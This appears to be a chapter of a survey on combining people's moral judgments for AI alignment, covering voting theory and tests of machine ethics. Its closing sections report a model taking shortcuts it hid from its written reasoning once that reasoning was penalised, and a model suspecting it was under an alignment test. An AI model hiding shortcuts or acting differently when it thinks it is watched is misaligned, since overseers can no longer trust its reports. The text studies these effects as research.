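Ge and colleagues proved that both failures can occur with a broad class of standard training objectives. They also proposed a rule that avoids them. It fills the ranking one place at a time. Each place goes to the response that wins the most majority contests, as long as the ranking respects every unanimous preference and a weighted sum of features can produce it.

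Newer methods are meant to stay closer to ordinary training. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) describes a 2025 method by Xiao and colleagues that counts only the majority's choice on each pair of responses. It satisfies both conditions, but only if the reward model can assign any reward to any response. Another 2025 method, by Procaccia and colleagues, reweights the comparisons so that adding near copies of a response does not distort the result.

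Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that the Pareto condition can fail even for more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some simple neural networks. They suggest changing the data instead. In the example above, the large differences between A, B and C dominate the training, and the tiny difference between C and its copy has little effect. If the differences between compared responses are spread evenly across all directions and are all the same size, then under suitable assumptions a weighted sum satisfies the Pareto condition, though the majority condition can still fail. Hollender and Kraiczy also treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, instead of people, as the voters. Unanimity is more common among a handful of principles than among thousands of people, so the Pareto condition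 applies to more cases.

Nasipuri and colleagues' program takes the data as given and adds a correction to each response's reward, just large enough to satisfy both conditions. The corrections exist only for responses that people have already judged, so a developer can use only the weighted sum for new ones. On data from real deliberations, a weighted sum trained to need few corrections violated unanimous or majority preferences 16.12% less often than the Bradley–Terry version.

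None of these repairs would help the low-income students. The Pareto condition does not apply, because the users disagree about the grant. The majority condition, where it applies, requires the reward model to rank other content above the grant.

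## Do fairness conditions for voting suit moral questions?

The Pareto and majority conditions in the last section come from voting theory, where people say what they want. Someone who advises on what a machine ought to do instead gives a judgment, which can be wrong. A condition that treats people's wishes fairly may therefore be a bad guide to combining their judgments.

### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three people advise the care robot whose owner has secretly stopped taking heart tablets. The owner's daughter puts health first. A friend wants the robot to keep its promise of secrecy but urge the owner to start taking the tablets again. A nurse thinks urging is the worst option, because it upsets the owner and protects nobody.

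| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | Tell the doctor | Urge | Say nothing |
| Friend | Urge | Say nothing | Tell the doctor |
| Nurse | Say nothing | Tell the doctor | Urge |

Majority voting ranks telling above urging, urging above saying nothing, and saying nothing above telling. The ranking is circular, as it was for the three plans earlier. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

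In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that other methods run into trouble too. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, list what Arrow required of a method that turns people's rankings into a group ranking:

- It works for any rankings that people might hold.
- The group ranking compares every pair of options and is transitive, so it contains no circles.
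- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group (the Pareto condition).
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two (independence).
- No single person's preferences always prevail (no dictator).

With three or more options and a finite number of people, no method meets all five conditions.

The clash is easy to prove for three people if we replace the ban on dictators with two stronger conditions. *Anonymity* means that it makes no difference who holds which ranking, and *neutrality between options* means that it makes no difference which option has which name.

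1. By independence, anonymity and neutrality, the method must settle every two-to-one split in the same way: for the two, for the one, or as a tie.
2. If the two always win, the advisers' rankings produce a circle. If the one always wins, they produce the same circle in reverse.
3. If every split is a tie, suppose the advisers change their rankings to tell, urge, nothing; tell, nothing, urge; and urge, tell, nothing. Telling now ties with urging, and urging ties with saying nothing, so telling must tie with saying nothing. But all three advisers prefer telling to saying nothing, so the tie violates the Pareto condition.

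Arrow's own proof needs neither anonymity nor neutrality, which makes the theorem much harder to escape.

Conitzer and colleagues report that the usual way out is to weaken independence. That leaves many methods to choose from, and they can disagree completely. In an example from the same paper, 23 people rank three options:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
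| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

C wins under the Borda rule. A wins under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place rankings. B wins under ranked pairs, which breaks a circle by ignoring the narrowest majority, here A's 12 to 11 majority over B.

### Why count everyone equally?

Anonymity rules out giving anyone's vote extra weight. Whether that is right depends on why the vote is held. Seth Baum (not Kevin Baum, who wrote with Slavkovik) distinguishes several reasons for basing a machine's ethics on the views of many people in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). One reason is procedural, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Another is that crowds may be wiser than individuals.

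The procedural reason supports anonymity among people whom a decision affects equally. It gives much less support to an equal vote for everyone who visits a website. The robot's owner has a stronger claim to a say about the heart tablets than a stranger, however wise.

Condorcet's jury theorem gives the wise-crowd reason a mathematical basis. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and three people judge it independently. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 64.8%. With 101 such people, it is right about 98% of the time. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, with the probability falling from 35.2% for three people to about 2% for 101.

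The theorem gives no special support to equal votes. If one of three independent judges is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, so following the better judge alone would be more accurate. The most accurate way to combine independent judges gives a judge who is right with probability *p* a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Under this formula, six of the weaker judges would have to agree to outvote the better one. The most accurate rule for this panel of three is therefore to always follow the better judge, which Arrow's conditions prohibit as a dictatorship.

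To use such weights, a designer has to know who the better judges are. A hospital can check a radiologist's diagnoses against later scans, but nobody has a comparable way to check judgments about whether to break a promise. Seth Baum makes a similar point about the wise-crowd argument as a whole, since claiming that crowds get better results requires a standard of "better" that does not come from the crowd. Equal weights may still be a sensible fallback, because the people with the power to certify moral experts are likely to certify themselves.

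The theorem also assumes statistical independence. If all three judges repeat what they read in one newspaper, the majority is right exactly as often as the newspaper. Conitzer and colleagues mention differences in expertise and evaluators' influence on one another as possible reasons to depart from anonymity.

Baum and Slavkovik doubt anonymity for another reason, that identity can matter morally. One of their examples is letting someone order lunch first on their birthday. But everyone at the table could have an equal vote and still vote for that. The example shows that a fair decision need not give everyone's *wishes* equal weight, but it can still count everyone's *judgments* equally. Their other example, that people's background and experience shape their moral perspective, is more of a problem for anonymity, since someone who has lived with a disability may know things about a care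 robot's effects that other voters don't.

### Neutrality, independence and unanimity

Neutrality between options keeps an election from favouring the party in power, but moral options do not always deserve equal treatment. Many courts require a unanimous jury to convict but not to avoid a conviction, because they regard jailing an innocent person as the worse mistake. The same reasoning can apply to the care robot. Suppose that wrongly telling the doctor is five times as bad as wrongly keeping quiet, that the two answers are equally likely beforehand, and that each adviser is right 60% of the time. Each vote by which one side leads then multiplies the odds that it is right by 1.5, so the robot should tell the doctor only if the votes for telling lead by at least four.

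Independence is attractive when the inputs are wishes, because what I think of a third restaurant seems to have no bearing on which of two others we should go to. But when the inputs are judgments, independence discards evidence. Suppose the 23 voters are now judging which ranking is true, every ranking is equally likely beforehand, and each voter has the same better-than-even chance of ordering any given pair correctly. The most likely true ranking is then the one that agrees with the most of the voters' 69 pairwise judgments. That ranking is B, C, A, which agrees with 39 of them, while no other ranking agrees with more than 37.

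This puts B above A although 12 of the 23 voters put A above B. The wider majorities for B over C and for C over A are indirect evidence for B over A, and they outweigh the direct evidence. If all 23 voters moved C to the bottom of their rankings, the indirect evidence would disappear and A would come first, though nobody had changed their mind about A and B. Anyone who takes votes as evidence of moral truth thus has a reason to give up independence, and Arrow's theorem is much less of a threat to them. (The Arrow condition on menus is a separate matter.)

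The Pareto condition, which requires a procedure to follow unanimous preferences, seems the safest of all if everyone affected has a vote, because overriding a wish they all share seems to help nobody. Seth Baum describes robots that manage livestock and learn their values only from humans. If the farm's managers all favor a painful practice, the Pareto condition requires the robots to rank it above the alternatives, because the animals have no vote to break the unanimity. Unanimity is also weaker evidence when the judgments share a source. Three advisers who reach the same verdict independently provide stronger evidence than three who learned it at the same school.

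### Lies and copies

Conitzer and colleagues give a simple example of strategic voting. Three evaluators rate a chatbot's response from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. The average is 5. If the first evaluator reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to their honest rating of 3. Using the median removes this incentive, since it is 6 whether the first evaluator reports 3 or 0. In general, however, no such fix exists. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards a false vote.

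Even evaluators with sincere moral views may misreport them, because someone convinced that a response is seriously wrong may feel obliged to exaggerate. Resistance to strategic voting therefore matters for both justifications of voting, because an exaggerated report gives its author more than an equal say and is also bad evidence.

*Clones* are options that every voter ranks next to each other. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52% want to eat at a Chinese restaurant and 48% at an Indian one. If someone lists the two floors of the Chinese restaurant separately and its supporters divide evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins with 48% of first places. Under the Borda rule, adding a clone can instead help an option win. In the earlier example of five people, three ranked the plans A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A, so C was a clone of B. Plan A wins by three votes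 to two without C, but B wins by seven points to six when C is included.

Resistance to clones matters for language models because standard training on human feedback implicitly uses the Borda rule, and many candidate responses are nearly the same. Baum and Slavkovik call resistance to clones and to strategy relatively uncontroversial. For clones, that seems right whether the inputs are wishes or judgments, because the number of versions of an act that a programmer lists is neither a reason for the act nor evidence that it is right. But it is hard to decide what counts as a clone, since swerving left and swerving right may be clones to every voter even though they kill different people.

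### When majorities accept the reasons and reject the conclusion

People can state a wish without giving a reason, but a moral judgment usually depends on reasons, and a vote on the reasons can support a different verdict from a vote on the verdict itself. Suppose the three advisers agree that the robot should tell the doctor if, and only if, the owner is in serious danger and the promise does not cover such danger.

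| | Serious danger? | Promise doesn't cover it? | Tell the doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Friend | Yes | No | No |
| Nurse | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each adviser is consistent, but most accept the first reason for telling, most accept the second, and most reject telling. The designer has to decide whether the robot should follow the votes on the reasons or the votes on the conclusion.

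Neither voting on the reasons nor voting on the conclusion is always more accurate. Suppose each adviser is right about each reason 60% of the time, independently. If both reasons hold, voting on the reasons correctly leads the robot to tell the doctor 42% of the time, compared with 30% for voting on the conclusion. If neither reason holds, voting on the reasons leads the robot to break its promise wrongly 12% of the time, compared with 7% for voting on the conclusion. So the choice depends partly on which mistake is worse, as it did with neutrality. Voting on the reasons also lets the robot give the owner a consistent explanation.

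But voting on each reason separately can overrule even a unanimous verdict. Suppose telling the doctor also requires a third reason, that the doctor could do something to help, and each adviser rejects a different one of the three. Every reason has a two-to-one majority, so the robot tells the doctor, although all three advisers think it should not. A designer who wants the robot to act on the reasons that the majority accepts has to give up the Pareto condition for verdicts.

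### Unanimity against personal liberty

Some decisions seem to belong to one person. Baum and Slavkovik give the example of someone who considers nudity wrong and wants their own phone to block it. A vote among all users about what the phone may show would violate that person's autonomy. Amartya Sen used the term *liberalism* for the requirement to leave some choices to individuals, and proved in 1970 that it can conflict with the Pareto condition.

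Suppose an assistant program can show a nude photograph to Iris, to Leo or to nobody. Iris disapproves of nudity and would prefer that nobody see the photograph, but she would rather see it herself than have Leo enjoy it. Leo thinks seeing it would do people good, Iris most of all.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Nobody sees it | Iris sees it | Leo sees it |
| Leo | Iris sees it | Leo sees it | Nobody sees it |

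If Iris decides what Iris sees, "nobody" ranks above "Iris". If Leo decides what Leo sees, "Leo" ranks above "nobody". Both of them prefer "Iris" to "Leo", so the Pareto condition ranks "Iris" above "Leo", which completes another circle. Giving up independence does not remove this circle, because the argument doesn't use that condition.

Sen's problem arises here because each person has a preference about what the other sees. We might dismiss such preferences as meddling if they were only wishes. Moral judgments are harder to dismiss this way, because it is normal for them to be about other people's conduct. Asking people for judgments instead of wishes is therefore likely to make the problem more common.

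In this case, liberty seems to matter more. The two agree that Iris should see the photograph only because each is trying to influence the other, and neither has agreed to give up control of their own phone. If they had made a real bargain to do so, the assistant could carry it out.

### Should social choice guide alignment?

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use voting theory to decide whose feedback to collect, in what form, and how to combine it. They expect the resulting systems to be fairer, more accurate on questions of fact, and easier for people to accept. For example, they propose having several evaluators rank each set of responses, then combining the rankings by an explicitly chosen rule before training the reward model.

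Seth Baum had already argued that voting cannot spare designers from making moral choices. Before any vote, they must settle three matters:

- **Standing** is the question of who counts. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and future generations and animals cannot vote at all.
- **Measurement** concerns how to find out what people think. An environmentalist who drives fast gives one answer in a questionnaire and another at the wheel. Across 41 studies of how people value the future, the annual discount rates ranged from −6%, which makes later benefits *more* valuable, to infinity, which makes them worthless.
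- **Aggregation** is the choice of rule. Microsoft's chatbot Tay in effect let people vote as often as they liked, and a noisy minority taught it obscenities.

A designer cannot leave these questions to the vote, because the answers determine who votes and how. Seth Baum notes that women in the United States first gained the right to vote when men voted to give it to them.

Baum and Slavkovik conclude that voting moves moral reasoning to a place where it is often harder to see. They explicitly disagree with Conitzer and colleagues, arguing that no collective procedure can avoid deep moral commitments.

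The best reply is to accept all of this but deny that it counts much against voting. Conitzer and colleagues ask who should give feedback and whether democratic norms such as anonymity apply to AI at all, so they hardly treat the procedure as neutral. The criticism succeeds against designers who use voting to avoid thinking about ethics, but it is weaker against those who use it because they owe other people a say. Designers who program in utilitarianism instead face the same problem, because they must also decide whether future generations and AIs count, as Seth Baum concedes. They also impose a moral theory on everybody.

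Turning a moral question into a question about voting rules can also make it easier to settle. People who will never agree about euthanasia may agree that nobody's vote should count twice, and they can examine a voting rule before they know whom it will favour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) similarly describes alignment as a search for fair principles for including the different values people hold. Developers who train on many people's feedback already combine judgments by some rule, so their choice is whether to examine it.

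The reply does not show that a fair result is correct. A fair vote may give a hospital good reason to have its robot keep patients' secrets, but a patient who dies as a result may still have been wronged. If a designer wants a permissibility function, the vote is evidence about what the function should return, and the quality of that evidence depends on the voters.

### Giving the minority its turn

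When a group makes many decisions by majority rule, a majority that always votes the same way wins every decision. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study rules that avoid this. The basic requirement is that if 40% of the voters agree with one another in every round, about 40% of the decisions should go their way.

One rule that meets it, *Sequential Phragmén*, treats each decision as a load of 1 carried by the voters who approve of it. In each round, it picks the option that keeps the heaviest load on any voter as low as possible. Suppose six advisers always want the robot to tell the doctor and four always want it to keep the secret. In the first decision, telling would put a load of 1/6 on each of the six, and secrecy a load of 1/4 on each of the four, so the robot tells. In the second, telling again would raise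 the load on each of the six to 2/6, which is more than 1/4, so the robot keeps the secret. If ties go to the majority, the first ten decisions are tell, keep, tell, tell, keep, tell, keep, tell, tell, keep, so the minority gets its way in four of the ten.

Chandak and colleagues also tested proportional rules on the Moral Machine data. They used a model of each of 197 countries as a voter and chose dilemmas to produce disagreement. A single model trained on all the countries together made the same decision as a plain vote for the most popular option in 84% of rounds. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly.

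The robot's ten patients might object to this procedure. Even if their situations are the same, the robot reveals the first patient's secret and keeps the second's only because a different adviser had the turn. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to what he called *checkerboard* laws, such as one that permits abortion only for women born on even days of the month. Waldron (2019), in *The Rise and Decline of Integrity*, explains the ideal behind Dworkin's objection, which is that a state should act on one coherent set of principles even when its citizens disagree about justice. Waldron connects this to the old idea of treating like cases alike.

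In *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?*, Marmor (2004) argues that Dworkin's example is bad. The abortion law is wrong because birthdays are no reason to treat women differently, and we don't need an ideal of coherence to see that. An arbitrary line can be justified when there is a good reason to draw a line somewhere, as with the voting age. Marmor adds that a state whose citizens reasonably disagree should not aim to make all its laws fit one moral doctrine.

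Both views count against taking turns over the ten patients. A lottery for the last dose of a drug is different, because only one person can have the dose, whereas the robot could treat all ten patients alike. Taking turns is also a poor way to find the right answer. If the majority has a 65% chance of being right, following it gets 6.5 of the ten cases right on average, while the six-four split gets 5.3. But the split guarantees that the robot won't get all ten wrong, which might matter to a designer who especially fears the same mistake in every case.

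Proportionality is more convincing when the decisions concern different questions. Chandak and colleagues give the examples of a coalition government's programme and a university department that hires someone every year. If the minority got its way about secrets and the majority about restraints, every patient with a secret would still receive the same treatment. But someone would have to decide which questions belong together, and might do so to one side's advantage. Chandak and colleagues warn that the order of the decisions can be manipulated too, and that no proportional rule is safe from strategic voting.

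A fixed scoring rule can also be proportional without taking turns. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) suppose that each group ranks cases by a weighted sum of their features. Averaging the weights can leave a minority unrepresented. They instead propose the *angular mean*, which treats each set of weights as a direction and picks the direction with the smallest average squared angle to them. They prove that if the cases vary equally in every direction, every group agrees with the resulting ranking on at least its share of comparisons in the long run. Because the weights never change, two patients with the same features always get the same score.

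Suppose 60% of the voters would rank patients for treatment only by their chance of recovery and 40% only by how long they have waited. The angular mean gives these features weights of about 0.81 and 0.59. The majority agrees with 80% of the resulting comparisons between patients and the minority with 70%, and each group can recognise its own reason in the result. Ordinary averaging does nearly as well here. Baharav and colleagues also found that all the rules they tried gave similar results on the original data from three studies of people's moral preferences, because the participants largely agreed.

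The rules differ most when the groups are directly opposed. If 60% want to put younger patients first and 40% want to put older ones first, averaging decides every case the majority's way. To give the minority its 40%, the angular mean has to put most of the weight on some feature that neither group cares about. If that feature is height, its weight is about 0.95 and the weight on youth is only 0.31, so the hospital ranks patients mostly by height. This ranking treats like cases alike, but a patient who loses a place for being short has the same complaint as a woman born on an odd day.

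## Can tests on cases show which procedure an agent follows?

A hospital could read the weights in its software's formula and find that it ranks patients mostly by height. A language model has billions of weights, and none is labeled with a term such as "height". Evaluators therefore usually give the model cases and try to infer its procedure from its answers.

### Moral Turing tests

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a test of this kind, the *moral Turing test*, in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). In Alan Turing's original test, a judge converses with a person and a machine without seeing either, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. The moral version limits the conversation to morality. The test is attractive because the judges don't have to agree on an ethical theory first.

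Conversation may reveal little about conduct, so the judges could instead read descriptions of what a person and a machine did. But then a machine could fail by behaving noticeably better than the person. Allen and colleagues therefore suggested a *comparative* version, in which the judges say whether one of the two is less moral than the other. The machine passes if they do not rate it below the person.

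The Psychologist describes an experiment along these lines by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues. Nearly 300 American adults read ten pairs of passages, each explaining why an act was or was not wrong. The acts ranged from holding someone at gunpoint to a man wearing a skirt to the office. In each pair, a person had written one passage and the language model GPT-4 the other. Without knowing this, the participants tended to rate the model's passages as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy, so the model passed the comparative test. When asked to pick out the computer's passages, they did better than chance, possibly because those passages were too good, so the model failed the original test. Neither result is much evidence of how the model would act, because someone can explain well why an act is wrong and still do it.

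In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) object that a test based on imitation is open to deception, can reward poor reasoning, and lets a machine pass by matching people when it could do better. They prefer verification, in which designers make the system's reasoning transparent, state its norms explicitly and check that the reasoning reliably produces the behaviour. Verification suits the aircraft with ranked duties, because researchers could prove things about it. It is much harder to apply to a language model, which has no explicit list of norms to check. Some still defend the test, including Bohn in *The Moral Turing Test*.

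Tolmeijer and colleagues found in their 2020 survey that more than half of the papers on early ethical machines had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios or a remark that the results looked reasonable. About half of the others tested the machine, and the rest offered a proof. The tests compared the machine's output with the opinions of laypeople, the opinions of experts, or the law. Expert opinion and the law are imperfect standards, because experts disagree and the law permits most lies. The survey found no common benchmarks, and few authors published their code. But most of these machines ran on rules that their developers had written, so evaluators only had to test whether the rules gave acceptable results. With a language model, evaluators also have to discover the rules.

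### Ten cases that agree and one that doesn't

Suppose two versions of the care robot's software decide when to reveal a secret the robot has promised to keep. The first calculates how much good revealing the secret would do, and reveals it if the answer is more than 10 units. The second follows a rule, and reveals the secret only if a life is in danger.

| | The owner's secret | Good done by telling | Life in danger? | First version | Second version |
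|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dyes their hair | 0 | No | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | Is planning a surprise party | 0 | No | Keep | Keep |
| 3 | Had cake for breakfast | 1 | No | Keep | Keep |
| 4 | Lost a library book | 2 | No | Keep | Keep |
| 5 | Missed a dental check-up | 3 | No | Keep | Keep |
| 6 | Has fallen out with a cousin | 4 | No | Keep | Keep |
| 7 | Has stopped taking heart tablets | 40 | Yes | Tell | Tell |
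| 8 | Plans to drive home drunk | 60 | Yes | Tell | Tell |
| 9 | Has severe chest pain | 70 | Yes | Tell | Tell |
| 10 | Has taken an overdose | 90 | Yes | Tell | Tell |
| 11 | Is selling the neighbours fake concert tickets | 15 | No | Tell | Keep |

An evaluator who stopped after ten cases would give both versions a perfect score and would not know which one the robot was running. The cases look varied, but across all ten, telling does a lot of good exactly when a life is in danger.

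Testing more cases rules out some procedures but can still leave many that fit the results. If four yes-or-no facts matter, there are 16 possible cases and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to assign one of two verdicts to each. Testing ten cases leaves six untested, so 2⁶ = 64 of these assignments fit all the results. If 20 facts matter, there are 1,048,576 cases, and testing a million of them would leave 48,576 untested.

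Most of the procedures that fit an agent's answers are silly, and an evaluator can reasonably ignore one that keeps every secret except on a single odd combination of facts. But the evaluator has to judge that it is silly, because the answers don't show this. Even procedures that agree on every possible case can differ in their reasons, as with the two self-driving cars that both hit the dog, where only one did so because it liked hitting dogs.

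### Who gets the kidney?

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave language models choices that other researchers had put to people. In each choice, two patients needed the one available kidney. In the first 14 choices, the patients differed in age, how much they drank before their diagnosis and how many children depended on them. The models mostly shared people's preference for younger patients and lighter drinkers. They differed on dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer.

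In a second experiment, 289 people and the models compared eight patients in all 28 possible pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or frequently, and was either healthy apart from the kidneys or in remission from skin cancer. The table shows how often DeepSeek-R1 chose each patient, as a share of that patient's comparisons. The last column shows the shares that would result from ranking patients strictly by age, then drinking, then health.

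| Patient | DeepSeek-R1 | Strict ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Young, rare drinker, healthy | 100% | 100% |
| Young, rare drinker, cancer | 81% | 86% |
| Young, frequent drinker, healthy | 72% | 71% |
| Young, frequent drinker, cancer | 53% | 57% |
| Old, rare drinker, healthy | 47% | 43% |
| Old, rare drinker, cancer | 31% | 29% |
| Old, frequent drinker, healthy | 16% | 14% |
| Old, frequent drinker, cancer | 0% | 0% |

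Dickerson and colleagues compare this pattern to a lexicographic ordering, in which no advantage in drinking or health can make up for being older. People were more flexible and ranked the old, healthy, rare drinker above the young, frequent drinker with cancer.

But a weighted sum explains DeepSeek-R1's ranking equally well. If youth is worth 4 points, rare drinking 2 and health 1, the eight patients score from 7 down to 0 in the same order as the table. Weights of 4, 3 and 2 give the people's order. Because each attribute has only two values, these 28 comparisons cannot distinguish an absolute priority for age from a heavy weight on it. A choice between a frequent drinker aged 30 and a rare drinker aged 31 could distinguish them, because strict priority favours the 30-year-old while almost any sensible weighting favours the 31-year-old.

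Some models had no stable procedure. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking before age when they could see their earlier answers, but age before drinking when each question was asked separately. When questions were asked separately, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose between a young frequent drinker and an old rare drinker in the same health by picking whoever was listed as Patient A. An evaluator who always listed the young patient as Patient A would have wrongly concluded that both models put age first.

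A fault in a test can also be mistaken for a fact about a model. When the researchers changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, six of the nine models switched patients in the same two of the 14 cases, whether the temperature went up or down. In one of those cases, they switched to the heavier drinker. It is hard to believe that six models changed their values in the same odd way, so someone may have listed those patients in the opposite order.

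### Indecision

On the first 14 choices, 17.31% of people's answers went against the majority, while the figure for the models ranged from 0.24% to 6.31%. The higher figure for people does not show that they were undecided, because each person may have had a firm view that differed from other people's. Each model's figure comes from asking the same model 60 times.

A better test added a third option, flipping a coin. People used it in cases of every kind, while the models seldom did, although Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the others. Rewording the option, for example as a request for more information, did not change the overall pattern. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may be out of date. Choosing the coin is also ambiguous, because someone might flip it when they cannot decide or because they believe, like Taurek, that both patients deserve an equal chance.

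Dickerson and colleagues then trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on 1,320 more. With the coin as an option, the best of the four, Qwen-3-14B, improved from predicting 45% of the decisions to 66%. A decision tree, which uses a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patients, predicted 64%, and a small neural network predicted 67%. Three very different procedures predicted people's decisions about equally well.

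The overall scores also don't show which cases the models got wrong. After training, the language models had learned roughly how often people flip a coin, but not in which cases. More than 60% of the models' coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had flipped.

### Can a test recover a theory that someone put in?

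Nobody knows which procedure an ordinary language model follows. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, partly avoided this problem by training models on known theories. They wrote four *constitutions*, or lists of principles. Three express consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and the fourth describes an agent subordinate to humans. A large model used each constitution to criticise and rewrite answers to harmful requests. The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Mistral 7B, on 500 of the rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

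They tested the copies on 240 harmful requests and on 360 statements about ethics, asking whether each statement was something the model would say. Another language model classified the replies.

| Constitution | Harmful answers | Replies favouring utilitarianism | Replies favouring deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 61% | 63% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 82% | 13% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 16% | 63% |
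| Virtue | 4.4% | 59% | 69% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 25% | 30% |

The consequentialist and deontological models respond to harmful requests in almost the same way, since both theories tell an agent not to help with a burglary, but their replies to the statements differ clearly. They differed even when all the rewritten answers used in training concerned harassment, so learning to refuse one kind of request for Kantian reasons changed what the model said about ethics in general. After this training, the consequentialist model favoured utilitarianism in 84% of replies and deontology in 32%, while the deontological model favoured utilitarianism in 35% and deontology in 96%.

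The constitution may have changed only what the model said. One of the deontological models called justice and honesty an "inviolable obligation", and its constitution uses the word "inviolable" often. A model could pick up a Kantian's vocabulary without choosing as a Kantian would, and the statements test only the vocabulary. Cases in which the two theories recommend different acts would be a stronger test.

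The statements also conflate the criterion of rightness with the decision procedure. The consequentialist constitution has an article that addresses this distinction and permits rules of thumb when they reliably lead to better outcomes. Yet the test expects a consequentialist to reject the statement that one should always follow precise moral rules even when this sometimes does more harm. A consequentialist who thinks a machine does the most good by never making exceptions could accept that statement as a description of its decision procedure, and would lose a point for doing so.

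Low scores also need careful interpretation. The subordinate model favoured deference to authority in only 33% of its replies, but it mostly hedged and openly disagreed with deference in only 5%. The low score is therefore not clear evidence that training failed.

### Scoring the reasons

Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, find that test designers rarely state whether a test measures the ability to judge an act, assess a set of options or choose among them. Existing tests also reveal little about which facts led to an answer.

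Some benchmarks break a theory into parts. The Greatest Good Benchmark scores two parts of utilitarianism separately: impartial concern for everybody and willingness to harm some people to help others. Many models give answers that strongly support the first and reject the second, a combination that matches neither public opinion nor the standard philosophical positions. A single score for "utilitarianism" would place these models somewhere in the middle and hide the difference between the two parts.

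Other tests examine the reasons a model gives. Dennis and colleagues describe the LLM Ethics Benchmark, which collects a justification with each rating and checks whether a model's values stay consistent across scenarios. *MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) pairs 1,000 moral scenarios with more than 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning about them should include or avoid, such as identifying a moral consideration or weighing a trade-off. Models' results on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict how well they did on MoReBench.

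This kind of scoring is useful for an agent that advises people, because the reasons are a large part of the advice. It is weaker evidence of which procedure the agent follows. For the eleventh secret, a rubric might give one point for mentioning the promise and another for mentioning the cheated neighbours. The two versions of the robot's software could each mention both, earn full marks and then do opposite things.

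### Does the written reasoning show the procedure?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not reveal the procedure they follow. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

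The model also took some shortcuts without mentioning them when there was no penalty, so reasoning that mentions no shortcut is poor evidence that the model took none. An admission is much better evidence that it did take one, as long as training has not taught the model to avoid admitting them.

Evaluators can also treat a stated reason as a prediction about other cases. Suppose the robot reveals that its owner has stopped taking heart tablets and writes that it did so because a life was in danger. The evaluator can change the case so that nobody's life is in danger but telling would do just as much good. If the robot still tells, the danger was not necessary for its decision, even though the robot gave it as the reason.

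### Agents that act over many steps

In most of these tests, an agent gives one answer at a time, but an agent at work makes a series of choices. Dennis and colleagues mention two sets of tests for agents that learn by acting, one based on text adventure games with moral labels and the other on the distribution of energy in a power grid. As far as they know, nobody outside the teams that made these two sets uses them.

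Tests of single choices cannot show how an agent treats a series of choices. Suppose an office assistant may not spend more than £100 on a task without approval. One procedure checks each purchase against the limit, and another checks the running total. An evaluator who tests one purchase at a time will find no difference between them at any price. Two purchases of £60 in the same task would reveal the difference, because each is under the limit but the total is over it.

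Longer tasks also make agents harder to compare, because early choices determine which later choices arise. If one robot tells the doctor about the tablets on Monday and another keeps quiet, only the second has to decide whether to lie when the doctor asks on Tuesday. It might therefore end the week with a worse record, even if both would have answered the doctor the same way. The evaluator can deal with this by starting both robots from the doctor's question on Tuesday.

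### When the model suspects a test

A choice between Patient A and Patient B, each with three listed attributes, looks like a test to anyone familiar with such tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in an alignment test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such a test.

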